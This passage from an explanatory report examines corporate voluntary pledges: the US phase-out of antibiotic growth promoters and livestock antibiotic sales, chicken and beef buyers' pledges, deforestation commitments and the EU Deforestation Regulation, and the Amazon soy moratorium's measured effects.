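2. Veterinarians may prescribe many drugs for illnesses that the label doesn't mention, but this freedom does not extend to medicated feed, and growth promotion is not an illness.
3. Once the maker removes growth promotion from the label, a farmer who uses the drug for that purpose breaks the law.

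The 26 companies could thus bind every livestock farmer in the country, including those who opposed the change. A company that held out could have sold growth promoters to its rivals' former customers, but none held out. The FDA finished the process in January 2017. Of 292 product approvals, makers had given up 84 entirely and put the other 208 under veterinary control, according to AASV's *FDA Announces Implementation of GFI #213* (2017).

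These are US sales of medically important antibiotics for food-producing animals:

| Year | Million kg | |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 7.69 | First year of reporting |
| 2015 | 9.70 | Peak |
| 2016 | 8.36 | Last year with growth promotion on labels |
| 2017 | 5.56 | Change fully in force |
| 2018 | 6.04 | |
| 2021 | 5.9 | |
| 2022 | 6.2 | |
| 2023 | 6.1 | |
| 2024 | about 7.1 | Up 16% in a year |

The figures up to 2018 come from a summary by the FDA (2019). The figures for 2021 to 2023 come from CIDRAP's *New FDA report shows more antibiotics being sold for food animals* and *FDA report shows small decline in sales of antibiotics for food-producing animals*. The 2024 figure is an estimate based on the FDA's statement that sales that year were 27% below the 2015 peak.

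This arrangement passes the counterfactual test better than the UK targets do. Sales rose every year from 2009 to 2015, fell by 14% in 2016, and then fell by 33% in 2017, when the change came fully into force. It is hard to think of anything else that would have caused such a large drop in 2017. In 2016, some makers and farmers may already have been preparing for the change, and chicken companies were carrying out their own pledges. The rebound in 2018 suggests that 2017 was unusually low, and the agency said it had expected some recovery as farmers adjusted to the new rules.

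The change reduced sales less than the label figures suggest. The FDA's *2017 Summary Report On Antimicrobials Sold or Distributed* (2018) shows that sales of drugs labeled for growth promotion fell from 5.8 million kg in 2016 to zero in 2017, but total sales fell by only 2.8 million kg. Most of these drugs were also approved for treating or preventing disease, and farmers evidently kept buying about half of the 5.8 million kg for those purposes.

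An official of the industry's trade association had said beforehand, in Agri-Pulse's *FDA says all but one animal drug company commit to antibiotic strategy*, that "very little" of the antibiotic supply went strictly to growth promotion. If so, the companies were giving up little, and the one-third fall in sales came mostly from the other half of the request, which ended the sale of these drugs without a veterinarian's approval. But farmers may have been using far more for growth than the industry admitted. Both changes took effect together, so the sales data cannot show which mattered more.

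The main gap in the restrictions is disease prevention. A farmer may still give a low dose to a healthy herd if a veterinarian authorises it to prevent an infection. Farm Forward reports that in 2026 more than 100 feed antibiotics had no defined limit on how long animals could receive them. The FDA has asked makers to add limits, but compliance is again voluntary.

### Why sales rose in 2024

Together with the smaller increases before it, the 16% rise in 2024 reversed more than a third of the fall between 2015 and 2017. The FDA's *Questions and Answers* points to disease, including outbreaks of bird flu in poultry and dairy cattle, and of avian metapneumovirus, a respiratory virus, in poultry. Farmers use antibiotics to treat the bacterial infections that follow these viruses.

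That can explain only part of the rise. Sales for chickens increased by 79%, the most of any species, according to *Sharp rise in livestock antibiotic use threatens life-saving medications* (2026), a report by the campaign organisation Environmental Working Group. But chickens received only 4% of the total, so they account for about an eighth of the increase in the weight of antibiotics sold. Chickens and turkeys together account for a third at most. Most of the rest was sold for pigs and cattle, and total meat production grew by less than 1%.

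Steven Roach of the Food Animal Concerns Trust, an advocacy group, doubts the disease explanation even for chickens. In CIDRAP's *US sales of antibiotics for livestock climbed 16% last year*, he blames the failure of both the meat industry and the government to set reduction targets. The UK record gives that view some support. Between 2014 and 2024, sales by weight fell by 57% in the UK and by about 25% in the United States, even though American farmers could still make cuts by ending the use of antibiotics for growth promotion. But the countries differ in many other ways, and the United States has no national system for recording how or why farmers use antibiotics, so nobody can properly test the competing explanations.

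### The chicken companies

Companies also made pledges about chicken, starting in 2014. Some promised to exclude only medically important antibiotics. Others, including Chick-fil-A and Tyson, went further and sold chicken raised with "no antibiotics ever".

Farm Forward calculated how antibiotic sales per kilogram of animal changed between 2016, the first year with separate figures for each species, and 2024. They fell by 55% for chickens, 17% for cattle and 13% for pigs, and rose by 14% for turkeys. Sales for chickens jumped in 2024. Judging by the size of that increase, they were about three quarters below their 2016 level in 2023.

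All four species came under the FDA's change at the same time, so the other three give a rough idea of what would have happened to chickens without the pledges. The drop for chickens was about 40 percentage points larger than for cattle and pigs. That difference probably overstates the pledges' effect, because antibiotics are easier to give up in chickens than in cattle. A broiler lives only six or seven weeks, and the company that sells it usually controls the hatchery and the feed. The FDA also warns against comparing species directly, though comparing each with its own past avoids the worst of the problem. However, the comparison leaves out large cuts that some companies made before 2016, which could make it understate the effect. The pledges probably did reduce use, but the national data can't show by how much.

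Tyson dropped its "no antibiotics ever" pledge for its own brand in 2023, and Chick-fil-A followed in 2024. Both now exclude only medically important antibiotics. Tyson cited scientific research and the health of its birds, while Chick-fil-A said it needed the change to maintain its supply of high-quality chicken.

The main drugs this allows again are ionophores, which control coccidiosis, a parasitic disease of the gut. Doctors don't use ionophores to treat people, and the FDA isn't concerned that resistance to ionophores used in animals will also protect bacteria against other drugs. Ionophores may also reduce the need for medical antibiotics, because coccidiosis damages the gut and makes bacterial infection more likely. However, researchers have found genes for ionophore resistance alongside genes for resistance to medical drugs in some gut bacteria. If bacteria pass on these genes together,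 feeding animals ionophores could favour both kinds of resistance. The risk is worth studying, but it is much less direct than the risk from feeding chickens a drug that doctors prescribe.

The companies therefore dropped the stricter promise but kept the part that matters most for human health. The new promise is harder to check because an inspector has to know which drug a bird received, whereas any antibiotic would have broken the old one.

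The jump in antibiotic sales for chickens came at about the same time, which raises the suspicion that a company broke its word. We can't tell from the FDA's figures, because the agency doesn't publish sales by buyer. The figures cover only medically important drugs, which Tyson and Chick-fil-A still exclude. If both kept to their new standards, the extra drugs went to birds outside their programmes, including sick birds that producers treated and then sold elsewhere.

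### The beef buyers

Restaurant chains promised less on beef, and later:

- McDonald's said in 2018 that it would measure antibiotic use in its main beef markets and set reduction targets by the end of 2020.
- Subway promised in 2015 to move its US restaurants to meat from animals that had never received antibiotics, with beef due by 2025.
- Taco Bell promised in 2019 to cut medically important antibiotics in its US and Canadian beef by 25% by 2025.

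An advocacy report in August 2026 concluded that all three companies had missed their pledges. It inferred this from their failure to show that they had met them. The criticism is fair, especially of a company that promised to measure its suppliers' use, and a chain that had succeeded would have good reason to advertise it. But this is weaker evidence than finding the drugs in use at a supplier, because a company that cut use by 25% and published nothing would look the same as one that did nothing.

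National sales data can't settle the matter either. Cattle still receive 41% of the medically important antibiotics sold for US livestock. According to Roach, sales for cattle have stayed about level while the herd has shrunk for three years, so use per animal has risen. But if a chain bought 2% of the country's beef and its suppliers cut their use by a quarter, sales for cattle would fall by only half a percent, far too little to notice among ordinary yearly changes.

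Beef is also harder to trace than chicken. A steer may pass through several owners between the ranch and the slaughterhouse, and one burger can contain meat from many animals. A restaurant chain needs treatment records from farms and feedlots it doesn't own, and many of these also sell to buyers that don't ask for records. The chains could still answer their critics by publishing their suppliers' antibiotic use in a starting year and in 2025, and having an outside auditor check the data for both years.

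## Did companies end deforestation in their supply chains by 2020 or 2025?

Companies as a group missed the 2020 deadline by a wide margin, and most were still far from meeting a 2025 deadline shortly before it passed. A few report that almost everything they buy is now free of deforestation, but a third of the 500 companies with the most influence on forests have made no commitment on deforestation.

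### What companies promised for 2020

The Consumer Goods Forum has roughly 400 members, including many of the world's largest retailers and food manufacturers. In November 2010, its board pledged to mobilise members' resources to "help achieve" zero net deforestation by 2020. A member could satisfy that wording by buying some certified palm oil, even if deforestation continued.

Net deforestation is the area of forest that people clear minus the area that they plant or that grows back. According to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, people clear 10.9 million hectares each year and forests expand elsewhere by about 6.8 million, so the net loss is about 4.1 million. If ranchers clear 1,000 hectares of rainforest and a paper company plants 1,000 hectares of eucalyptus, net deforestation is zero, although the plantation shelters few of the species that lived in the rainforest.

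A net target is also harder to check than a ban. To enforce a ban on goods from newly cleared land, an inspector only needs to know whether each plot was forest on the cut-off date. For a net target, someone also has to decide which new trees count, who gets credit for them and what happens if they die. The Forum's short resolution settled none of this, and didn't even specify whether the balance should come to zero for each member, each commodity or the whole world.

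In September 2014, endorsers of the New York Declaration on Forests, including more than 50 companies, promised to support and help meet the goal of eliminating deforestation from the production of commodities such as palm oil, soy, paper and beef by 2020. Dropping the word "net" made this goal clearer, but it had no common cut-off date, and the endorsers promised only to support it. Companies and governments also shared a broader aim of halving natural forest loss by 2020 and ending it by 2030.

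### What happened when 2020 came

The Forum acknowledged before the deadline that it would miss its goal, and said the causes of deforestation had turned out to be more complex than almost anyone realised in 2010. That explanation has some merit, because a supermarket can't stop a farmer from clearing land to supply somebody else. But members did control their own purchases, and tracing them was an obvious first step. Even in 2025, only 14% of the large companies assessed near the consumer end of supply chains reported having a system for tracing their goods, according to Mongabay (2026).

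In 2020 the Forum set up the Forest Positive Coalition, in which about 20 of its members promised to clean up their own supply chains and work with suppliers and governments in the regions they buy from. Most Forum members did not join, but those that did promised things they could actually do.

Six outside organisations formed a group in 2015 to monitor the New York Declaration, according to *What is the Forest Declaration Assessment?* by Forest Declaration Assessment Partners. In 2019 the group concluded that the 2020 goals were probably out of reach. Annual loss of tree cover had averaged over 40% more since the signing than in the years before it.

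New deadlines then replaced 2020. At the Glasgow climate summit in 2021, governments promised to end deforestation by 2030, and many large companies set 2025 as the deadline for their own supply chains. The 2025 promises were usually easier to check because they applied to named goods and had a cut-off date. But a later cut-off date also allows companies to accept produce from land cleared earlier. For example, a buyer that promised in 2014 to end deforestation by 2020, and now uses a cut-off date of December 2020, can accept produce from forest that farmers cleared at any time between those dates.

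### What the company scores show

Global Canopy, a non-profit based in Oxford, publishes the Forest 500, an annual assessment of the 500 companies with the greatest influence on deforestation through what they produce or buy. Its researchers read what each company has made public. They score the strength of its commitments, how far it has carried them out, what it reports, whether it has its claims verified, and its record on related human rights abuses. The newest results, in Global Canopy's *Forest 500 data shows regulation is driving corporate action on deforestation* (2026), barely differ from those of the year before, in Global Canopy's *Companies profit, forests fall*:

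| | 2024 assessment | 2025 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders: strong commitments for every commodity, and better implementation than most | 16 | 19 |
| Partial commitments or weak implementation | 316 | 313 |
| No commitment for any commodity | 168 | 168 |

The totals in the last row are identical but may not count the same companies, although 24 companies have published no commitment in the 12 years since the assessments began. In the middle group, 132 of the 313 companies reported some progress over the year, which the totals don't show. A longer trend is hard to establish because Global Canopy added 150 companies and three commodities in the 2024 assessment, so comparing these totals with earlier ones would mostly measure the change in the sample.

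Fourteen companies dropped a commitment, weakened its wording or left a certification scheme. One was Nike, which in 2024 had promised to protect priority forests and to buy packaging certified by the Forest Stewardship Council, the largest green label for timber. Nike then removed pulp and paper from its public sustainability reporting, according to Global Canopy's *Data points to EU forest law spurring action on key supply chains* (2026).

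Minerva, a Brazilian meatpacker, disputes its place on that list. Global Canopy included Minerva because the company's latest filing mentions only illegal deforestation, but Minerva told Mongabay that its public goal had covered only illegal deforestation since 2021. Whether or not Minerva changed its position, its goal is weaker than a promise of zero deforestation. Brazilian law lets landowners clear some of their forest, so a company can keep a promise about illegal clearing and still buy cattle from land that was forest a year ago.

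The scores use only public documents, so they miss anything a company has done but not published. Each company also counts once, regardless of how much forest its suppliers could clear. The researchers finished their work on 17 November 2025, six weeks before the deadline that many companies had set themselves. Those six weeks probably didn't change much, because only 120 of the 500 companies reported that, for at least one commodity, more than half of the volume they handled was free of deforestation and conversion (turning other natural land, such as savanna, into farmland).

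### How much of what companies buy is deforestation-free

CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data from companies, asks them about the volumes they buy and produce. It analyses the answers with the Accountability Framework initiative, a coalition of environmental and human rights groups that publishes common definitions for forest pledges. In 2025, 1,583 companies described how they manage deforestation, according to the initiative's *New insights from the AFi and CDP show company progress on deforestation* (2026). Of these, 647 had worked out how much of their volume was free of deforestation or conversion, up from 445 in 2023.

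Only 120 companies reported that every supply chain they disclosed was at least 90% deforestation-free. That is 8% of all the companies that responded, and 19% of those that had calculated their deforestation-free share. The 936 that hadn't calculated it might be doing better or worse than their reports suggest, and most of them probably don't know which. The 90% threshold is also lenient for large buyers, since a trader that handles 10 million tonnes could meet it with a million tonnes from newly cleared land.

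Results differ greatly between commodities. About 11% of disclosures on timber were of high quality and reported more than 90% of the volume as free of deforestation, compared with 8% for palm oil, 3% for cattle products (about eight of 277 disclosures) and 2% for soy (about six of 307). Timber and palm oil had the best results, but beef causes more deforestation than any other commodity.

Companies report their own data to CDP, and those with something to hide can decline to answer. Outside checks are common but vary in strength. In every sector except cattle, companies rely most on third-party certification. Nestlé, which Global Canopy counts among the leaders, says that 96.7% of its main supply chains for meat, palm oil, soy and several other goods were deforestation-free at the end of 2025. It bases this figure on satellite monitoring, visits, certification and tracing purchases to regions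 where it considers the risk low. A shipment from a low-risk region can count as deforestation-free even if nobody has checked the farm.

The 2025 filings cannot show whether companies met their 2025 targets, because companies submitted them before the year ended. The Accountability Framework initiative expects the 2026 filings to show this for many companies. If a company publishes no figure for its target year, readers will not be able to tell whether it met the target, as happened with the restaurant chains' beef pledges.

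### Why forest loss and company scores diverge

The Forest Declaration Assessment measures deforestation using satellite data on tree cover loss and a map of the likely causes, which it uses to exclude areas where trees should grow back. By this method, the world lost 8.1 million hectares of forest in 2024, barely less than the 2018–2020 average. The assessment concluded in 2025 that voluntary action by companies had not curbed forest loss at scale.

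Despite the fall to 7 million hectares in 2025, the 2026 edition puts the world 70% off track, up from 63% before. The assessors draw a straight line from the 2018–2020 average to zero in 2030 and compare each year's loss with it. The line was at about 5 million hectares for 2024 and 4.2 million for 2025, according to allAfrica. Actual loss fell by slightly more than the line did, but the percentage gap grew because the line was lower. Over the five years since 2021, people cleared 10.7 million hectares more than the line allowed.

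Because of leakage, companies' scores can improve without any reduction in deforestation. Suppose a region has 100 equal farms, 20 of them on newly cleared land. Companies with a pledge buy half the crop, at first from 40 old farms and 10 new ones. They then switch to 50 old farms, and other buyers take the crop from the remaining 30 old farms and all 20 new ones. The pledged companies' purchases have gone from 80% to 100% deforestation-free, but every farm still sells its whole crop.

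With these numbers, the pledge affects the new farms only once the companies that made it want to buy more than 80% of the crop. It could work sooner if other buyers paid less for produce from cleared land, since clearing would then earn less. A buyer can also help by paying farmers to raise yields on land they already use, but a measure of deforestation-free volume doesn't distinguish that buyer from one that only switched suppliers.

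The companies' supply chains also account for only part of deforestation. Global Canopy links the production of its nine commodities to 68% of deforestation between 2013 and 2023. Even if all 500 companies ended deforestation in their supply chains, the other 32% would remain, along with any caused by other buyers of the nine commodities. Farmers also clear forest for staple crops such as maize and cassava, which they eat or sell nearby. This matters more as forest loss shifts towards tropical Africa, where it has reached a scale comparable to Latin America's for the first time, according to allAfrica.

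Deforestation can also fall faster than companies' Forest 500 scores improve. In 2025, forest losses in Latin America, where governments had stepped in, were 33% below the 2018–2020 average, a far larger change than any in the Forest 500. *Declines in deforestation aren't driven by corporate sustainability pledges* (Tasoff, 2026) reports that clearing for palm oil in Indonesia declined almost equally in supply chains with and without zero-deforestation pledges. But government protection can lapse too. Colombia's new president has revoked restrictions on mining, and Peru's has promised to speed up mining projects.

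### What the EU law requires

The EU Deforestation Regulation turns a promise much like the companies' own into a condition of sale. It covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy and wood, along with many products made from them. In outline, it works like this:

1. The company that first puts the goods on the EU market, or exports them from it, collects the coordinates of the land they came from.
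2. It checks that nobody has cleared forest there since 31 December 2020 and that the producer obeyed local law.
3. It files a statement in an EU database before it sells or exports the goods.
4. National authorities inspect a sample, with more checks on goods from countries that the EU classes as high risk.

Each member state must set its maximum fine at at least 4% of a company's annual EU turnover. A free rider therefore risks a penalty that no joint pledge could impose, and the rule applies equally to companies that made no pledge.

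The law entered into force in June 2023, but its main duties have not yet applied to anyone. EU legislators have postponed them twice:

| Decision | Start for large and medium-sized companies | Start for most micro and small companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original law, 2023 | 30 December 2024 | 30 June 2025 |
| First postponement, December 2024 | 30 December 2025 | 30 June 2026 |
| Second postponement, December 2025 | 30 December 2026 | 30 June 2027 |

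The dates come from the European Parliament, Forest Policy's *EU Regulation on Deforestation-free Products (EUDR)* and Linklaters' *EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026). In early December 2026, the first companies therefore still had a few weeks before they had to comply. Speculation about another delay continued into the autumn. Bambridge-Sutton (2026), in *The EUDR is on the horizon*, described strong opposition from the United States but support from most of the industry, including the chocolate makers Barry Callebaut and Ferrero. At the end of October the start date was still 30 December, according to Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026).

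Legislators have also eased the law's requirements. Under the December 2025 deal, companies further down the chain no longer have to file their own statements, according to PaperFirst's *Clarity and predictability to ensure a smooth entry into application*. In July 2026 the European Commission adopted a new product list that removes hides and leather, among other things, and adds soluble coffee and some palm oil derivatives. The additions would apply from 30 December 2027, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels adopts implementation measures for EU's Deforestation Regulation* (2026). The Commission sent the list to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, for scrutiny before it could take effect.

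### Did companies act because the law was coming?

Global Canopy argues that the law was changing companies' behaviour before it applied. In the 2025 assessment, 68 of the 500 companies cited it in public documents about their action on forests, and 45 gave it as a reason for working to trace their goods. The number of companies with a public tracing system rose for eight of the nine commodities. Other companies may have prepared in private, which would make 68 an undercount.

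Two companies framed their work in ways that are hard to explain without the EU's law. Domino's Pizza said it aimed to make its European operations comply with the law by the end of 2025. The region and the date both match the law as it then stood, and a general wish to protect forests would not explain either. Domino's did not tell Mongabay whether it had met its aim. Corporación Perhusa, a Peruvian coffee company, used official deforestation maps to check its plots against the EU's requirements.

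The general rise in tracing is weaker evidence, because a company that was going to build a tracing system anyway has every reason to mention the law in its report, especially to European customers. Global Canopy also campaigns against further delays, so it has an interest in showing that the law works. The one exception among the nine commodities is beef, which the law covers and which causes the most deforestation. This shows that a coming law was not enough on its own, but it doesn't refute the argument, because beef is unusually difficult to trace and much of it never goes to Europe.

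Campaigns explain the differences between commodities better than the law does. *Forest 500 data shows regulation is driving corporate action* (Rollscane, 2026) reports that 76% of companies that deal in palm oil have deforestation-free commitments, compared with 29% of those that deal in leather. Half of the palm oil companies report a tracing system, compared with 18% of coffee companies. The law covered all of these goods when the researchers assessed the companies, so it can't account for these gaps. Palm oil companies had faced two decades of pressure from campaigners and customers, which could explain why they were ahead in 2025. The law could still explain why companies in other sectors started to act.

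A proper test would compare companies that sell to the EU with similar ones that don't, using data from before and after the Commission proposed the law in 2021. If the law caused the rise in tracing, tracing should have risen faster among companies that sell to the EU, and the gap should have narrowed whenever a postponement became likely. Some observers expect delays to have that effect. Tina Schneider of the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, told Mongabay that the shifting rules make it harder for companies to decide what systems to build.

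Even a clear rise in tracing would not show that the law had saved any forest, because an exporter can send produce from old farmland to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, as in the example of the 100 farms. The law's effect on forests depends on how much of each crop Europe buys and on whether other large markets adopt similar rules.

The Commission's decision on leather may provide a useful test of the law's influence. Inditex, Puma, Kering, BMW and Volkswagen were among the companies that improved their tracing of leather while they expected the law to cover it. If they stop now, the law was probably the main reason. If they continue, the reason could be customers' demands, the companies' own targets for 2030, or the law's continued coverage of beef from the same cattle.

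## Why did the Amazon soy moratorium work, and why did traders leave it?

The soy moratorium worked because the companies that bought about 90% of the Amazon's soy all refused soy from newly cleared land, which satellites could detect. The best available study estimates that the pact prevented about 1.8 million hectares of deforestation in its first ten years, give or take 0.9 million. The traders left in January 2026, days after the state of Mato Grosso, which grows most of the Amazon's soy, began denying tax benefits to companies that took part.

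### The 2006 campaign

Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, trace the pact to a May 2006 Greenpeace report. In it, Greenpeace linked three American traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to the loss of millions of hectares of Amazon forest and called on them to leave the region. Rajão, Valdiones and colleagues (2026), in *End of the Soy Moratorium puts 13 million hectares in the Amazon at risk*, write that the campaign nearly led large buyers, especially in Europe, to boycott Amazon soy. In July 2006 Brazil's two soy traders' associations, Abiove and Anec, announced that for two years their members would buy no soy from newly cleared Amazon land.

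The threat of a boycott meant that traders could lose sales to European buyers if they did nothing. A boycott of all Amazon soy would have hurt careful traders along with careless ones, so it made sense for them to act together. Because the two associations handled about 90% of the trade, a signatory had little reason to fear that an outsider would take its business.

The traders intended the ban to be temporary and renewed it every year or two until 2016. That year, the parties agreed to keep it until Brazil's own forest controls were good enough to replace it.

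### How the pact worked

A working group of traders, campaign groups and government agencies ran the pact. It followed the same steps each year:

1. The group commissioned satellite maps of soy fields in the Amazon. It concentrated on municipalities with more than 5,000 hectares of soy, which together had 98% of the soy area in 2018/19, according to Rausch, in *Brazil’s Amazon Soy Moratorium*.
2. It compared these maps with the government's satellite records of deforestation since July 2008, looking for soy on cleared patches larger than 25 hectares.
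3. It matched each offending field to a farm, using field visits and the Rural Environmental Registry, a public database in which landholders record their boundaries.
4. It put the farm on a list of violators.
5. Traders had to check the list before buying, and auditors checked the traders.

In the 2022/23 season the list blocked about 2,000 farms, 5% of the total, which grew 250,000 hectares of soy that broke the rule. Blocked farmers could still sell to cooperatives and small traders, but Rajão and colleagues report that they usually got a lower price, so clearing forest for soy paid less even when a farmer found a buyer.

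The signatories' large market share made evasion difficult. In the earlier example of 100 farms, 20 of them on newly cleared land, if the companies with a pledge buy 90% of the crop, other buyers need only ten farms' worth, so at least ten of the 20 new farms have no buyer. The signatories' share may have shrunk since 2006. Rajão and colleagues put the share of Amazon soy handled by large multinational signatories at about 60%, but this figure may leave out Brazilian companies that had also signed.

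The ban on soy from newly cleared land also had no end date. A rancher who cleared forest and hoped to sell the land to a soy farmer would get less for it, because the main buyers would never take soy grown there. The pact could thus discourage even people who had never grown soy from clearing forest.

Farmers could also expand onto land that was already cleared. *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 9.7 and 15 million hectares of suitable land had been cleared before the cut-off date. Amazon soy production rose from 4.9 million tonnes in 2006 to 17.2 million in 2019, according to the UCSB Bren School. Traders could refuse soy from new clearings without running short, which made this promise much easier to keep than one that would have limited their growth.

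### Soy on newly cleared land

*Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues, 2015) found that nearly 30% of new soy fields in the Amazon directly replaced forest in the two years before the pact. By 2014 the share was about 1%, even though farmers had added 1.3 million hectares of soy. In the Cerrado, the bordering savanna where the pact did not apply, 11% to 23% of new soy replaced native vegetation each year from 2007 to 2013.

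The share of new soy in the Amazon that replaced forest stayed low. Of the roughly 6 million hectares of soy that farmers had added by 2024, only 4% replaced forest, according to Rajão and colleagues. That period includes Jair Bolsonaro's presidency from 2019 to 2022, when the government weakened its environmental controls and overall deforestation rose. If those controls alone had kept soy out of the forest, more soy should have replaced forest in those years.

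Gibbs and colleagues also compared the pact with the Forest Code, Brazil's main law on clearing private land. In Mato Grosso, at least 627 soy farms cleared forest illegally while the pact was in force, but traders excluded only 115 farms for violating the pact. This suggests that farmers took the traders' list more seriously than the law. But the pact was easier to obey, because it covered only the land where soy grew. A farmer who cleared forest for cattle and kept soy on old fields broke the law but not the pact.

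That gap in the rule is one reason the share of soy on cleared land cannot show how much forest the pact saved. Another is that deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon began falling two years before the pact, and dropped by 84% between 2004 and 2012. In those years the government created reserves, raised penalties and cut off rural credit to farmers who broke forest rules. Falling crop prices in the late 2000s also made new land less attractive.

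### Separating the pact from laws and prices

Heilmayr and colleagues tried to isolate the pact's effect with a method called triple differences. They laid a grid over the Amazon and the Cerrado, with a point every two kilometres, and used satellite data to find whether and when each forested point lost its trees between 2002 and 2016. They then compared deforestation before and after 2006, in the Amazon and the Cerrado, and on land suitable and unsuitable for soy.

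The first two comparisons, for soy-suitable land only, look like this:

| Share of forest on soy-suitable land cleared each year | Before the pact | 2006–2016 | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 3.2% | 1.1% | −2.1 |
| Nearby Cerrado | 2.7% | about 1.3% | −1.4 |

Clearing fell in both places, but by about 0.7 points more in the Amazon. A fall in soy prices can't easily explain the difference, because farmers on both sides of the boundary sell into the same market. Federal policy is a less likely explanation than it seems, because the government's main plan against deforestation applied on both sides. The plan covered the "Legal Amazon", an administrative region that is larger than the forest and includes the Cerrado land in the comparison.

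However, officials may have concentrated on the forest and watched the Cerrado less closely. The third comparison deals with this. Stricter policing of the Amazon should also have reduced clearing on land where soy won't grow, but the pact should have had little effect there. So the researchers worked out the same difference for unsuitable land and subtracted it:

effect of the pact = (change on Amazon soy land − change on Cerrado soy land) − (change on other Amazon land − change on other Cerrado land)

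On unsuitable land the difference was 0.13 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Subtracting that from the difference on suitable land leaves a little under 0.6. The full model, which also adjusts for differences between states, municipalities and years, gives 0.66 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.98.

The moratorium reduced deforestation on soy-suitable Amazon land by about 35% compared with what would have happened without it. Over ten years, it prevented the clearing of an estimated 18,000 square kilometres (1.8 million hectares), with a range from 9,000 to 27,000. This was only a quarter of the total fall in clearing on that land. The rest had other causes, including government policy.

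The estimate would be badly wrong only if something other than the pact reduced clearing after 2006 on soy-suitable land in the Amazon, without doing the same on soy-suitable land in the Cerrado or on other land in the Amazon. For example, inspectors might have pursued Amazon soy farmers especially hard. The researchers tested several possible causes, including satellite policing, the credit restrictions and a government blacklist of municipalities with high deforestation, and the effect remained. Clearing in these areas also followed similar trends before 2006, though the data cover only a few of those years.

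The effect depended heavily on enforcement. In Mato Grosso and neighbouring Pará, the researchers compared places according to whether the working group monitored them and whether the farm was in the public registry:

| Soy-suitable forest | Change in yearly clearing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Pact in force, but no monitoring or registration | −0.16, not distinguishable from zero |
| Registration without the pact | −0.05, not distinguishable from zero |
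| Pact and registration | −1.15 |
| Pact and monitoring | −1.14 |
| Pact, monitoring and registration | −1.53 |

The traders' promise had no detectable effect where nobody could trace a violation. Part of this pattern may reflect where the monitoring took place, since the working group monitored the places with the most soy, where a rule about soy could prevent the most clearing. Farmers who wanted to sell to the signatories also had a reason to register. But registration on its own achieved almost nothing, which suggests that the registry mattered because it let the traders identify which farmers to refuse to buy from.

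Rausch and Gibbs co-wrote all three main studies cited here, so the studies are not fully independent evidence. Heilmayr and colleagues have published their data and code, so critics can check their work. A study by IBCI, a Brazilian competition institute, reaches the opposite conclusion, that the pact did not reduce deforestation. The farm lobby used that study in the Supreme Court, but experts interviewed for Repórter Brasil's *Estudo opõe ruralistas e ambientalistas no STF* (2026) found flaws in its methods.

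### Did the clearing move elsewhere?

Leakage could distort the estimate in two ways. If farmers moved their clearing from the Amazon to the Cerrado, the pact saved less forest than the Amazon figures imply. The Cerrado would also be a poor comparison, because the pact would have increased clearing there. For example, if the two areas are the same size and farmers shift 1,000 hectares of clearing from the Amazon to the Cerrado, the gap in clearing between them grows by 2,000 hectares, although the total area cleared stays the same.

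Heilmayr and colleagues checked whether clearing had moved from the Amazon to the Cerrado (leakage) by looking near the boundary between them, assuming that farmers who gave up on the Amazon would prefer to stay close to it. Soy-suitable land in the Cerrado within 100 kilometres of the boundary did not lose vegetation faster than land further away. But they found significant leakage in Mato Grosso alone, as an earlier study of the state had. The other states showed a slight change in the opposite direction, so the average was close to zero. That average is a fair answer for the region as a whole, but the leakage in Mato Grosso deserves extra weight because most of the Amazon's soy grows there.

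The second worry was that soy farmers would buy old pasture and ranchers would use the money to clear forest somewhere else. If this had happened on a large scale, clearing for purposes other than soy should have risen in the Amazon compared with the more distant Cerrado. Instead it fell slightly, as one would expect if the pact had made land speculation less profitable. The researchers also found no extra clearing in parts of the Amazon that the working group didn't monitor, or on the parts of soy farms where farmers grew something else.

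None of these tests can detect leakage over long distances. If Brazilian traders bought less soy from new Amazon fields and the world price rose a little, a farmer in another country might have cleared land as a result. Rausch and colleagues accept that the pact may have pushed some deforestation to other regions such as the Cerrado, but they still consider it the most effective voluntary supply-chain policy so far. There is strong evidence that the pact saved forest in the Amazon, but the net area saved worldwide is unknown and probably smaller.

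### The farmers' case

The Forest Code generally requires a farmer in the Amazon to keep 80% of the land as forest. A farmer with 1,000 hectares of forest could legally clear 200, but the signatories would not buy soy grown on land cleared after July 2008. The working group blocked whole farms, so a farmer who planted soy on one newly cleared field could also lose these buyers for the rest of the crop.

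Farmers' groups objected that foreign companies and campaigners had in effect overruled Brazil's elected legislature. In 2019 Aprosoja, the soy growers' association, joined members of Bolsonaro's government in calling the pact undemocratic. According to Dialogue Earth, Aprosoja and Famato, another farmers' association, also argue that the moratorium holds back production and limits a state's ability to set its own rules against deforestation.

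The complaint about competition is serious. A farmer can sell elsewhere if one trader refuses to buy, but has few options if nearly all of them refuse. The traders' large market share made the pact effective, but it also gave farmers a reason to complain. If the same companies had jointly agreed to avoid farms that asked for higher prices, most people would call it a cartel.

Rausch and colleagues compared soy markets covered by the pact with nearby markets outside it, and found no systematic difference in the average price farmers received. This counts against the idea that traders used the pact to push down prices. The 5% of farmers on the list could still have lost money, because their lower prices would hardly change the average.

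Most farmers had also cleared their land before 2008, so they lost nothing under the pact. Now that it has ended, its signatories can buy soy grown on about 739,000 hectares of suitable land that owners cleared legally after the cut-off date, mostly on properties that now grow no soy. Estimates of how much more land soy farmers could clear differ widely. Rausch and colleagues put it at about 60,000 hectares, less than 1% of the Amazon's soy area. Rajão and colleagues count 835,000 hectares of forest on farms with soy beyond what the law requires owners to keep, equal to roughly a tenth of the soy area. Some of the gap may come from how each group defined a soy farm and whether it counted forest unsuitable for soy. If the higher estimate is right, the farmers gave up a substantial amount of land they could have cleared.

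The pact's defenders point out that most of the farmers it blocked had also broken the law. According to Abiove, owners had no permit for 97% of the deforestation on the blocked farms. This weakens the claim that the pact punished law-abiding farmers. But a missing permit does not prove that an owner cleared more than the 20% limit, since some might have received a permit if they had applied.

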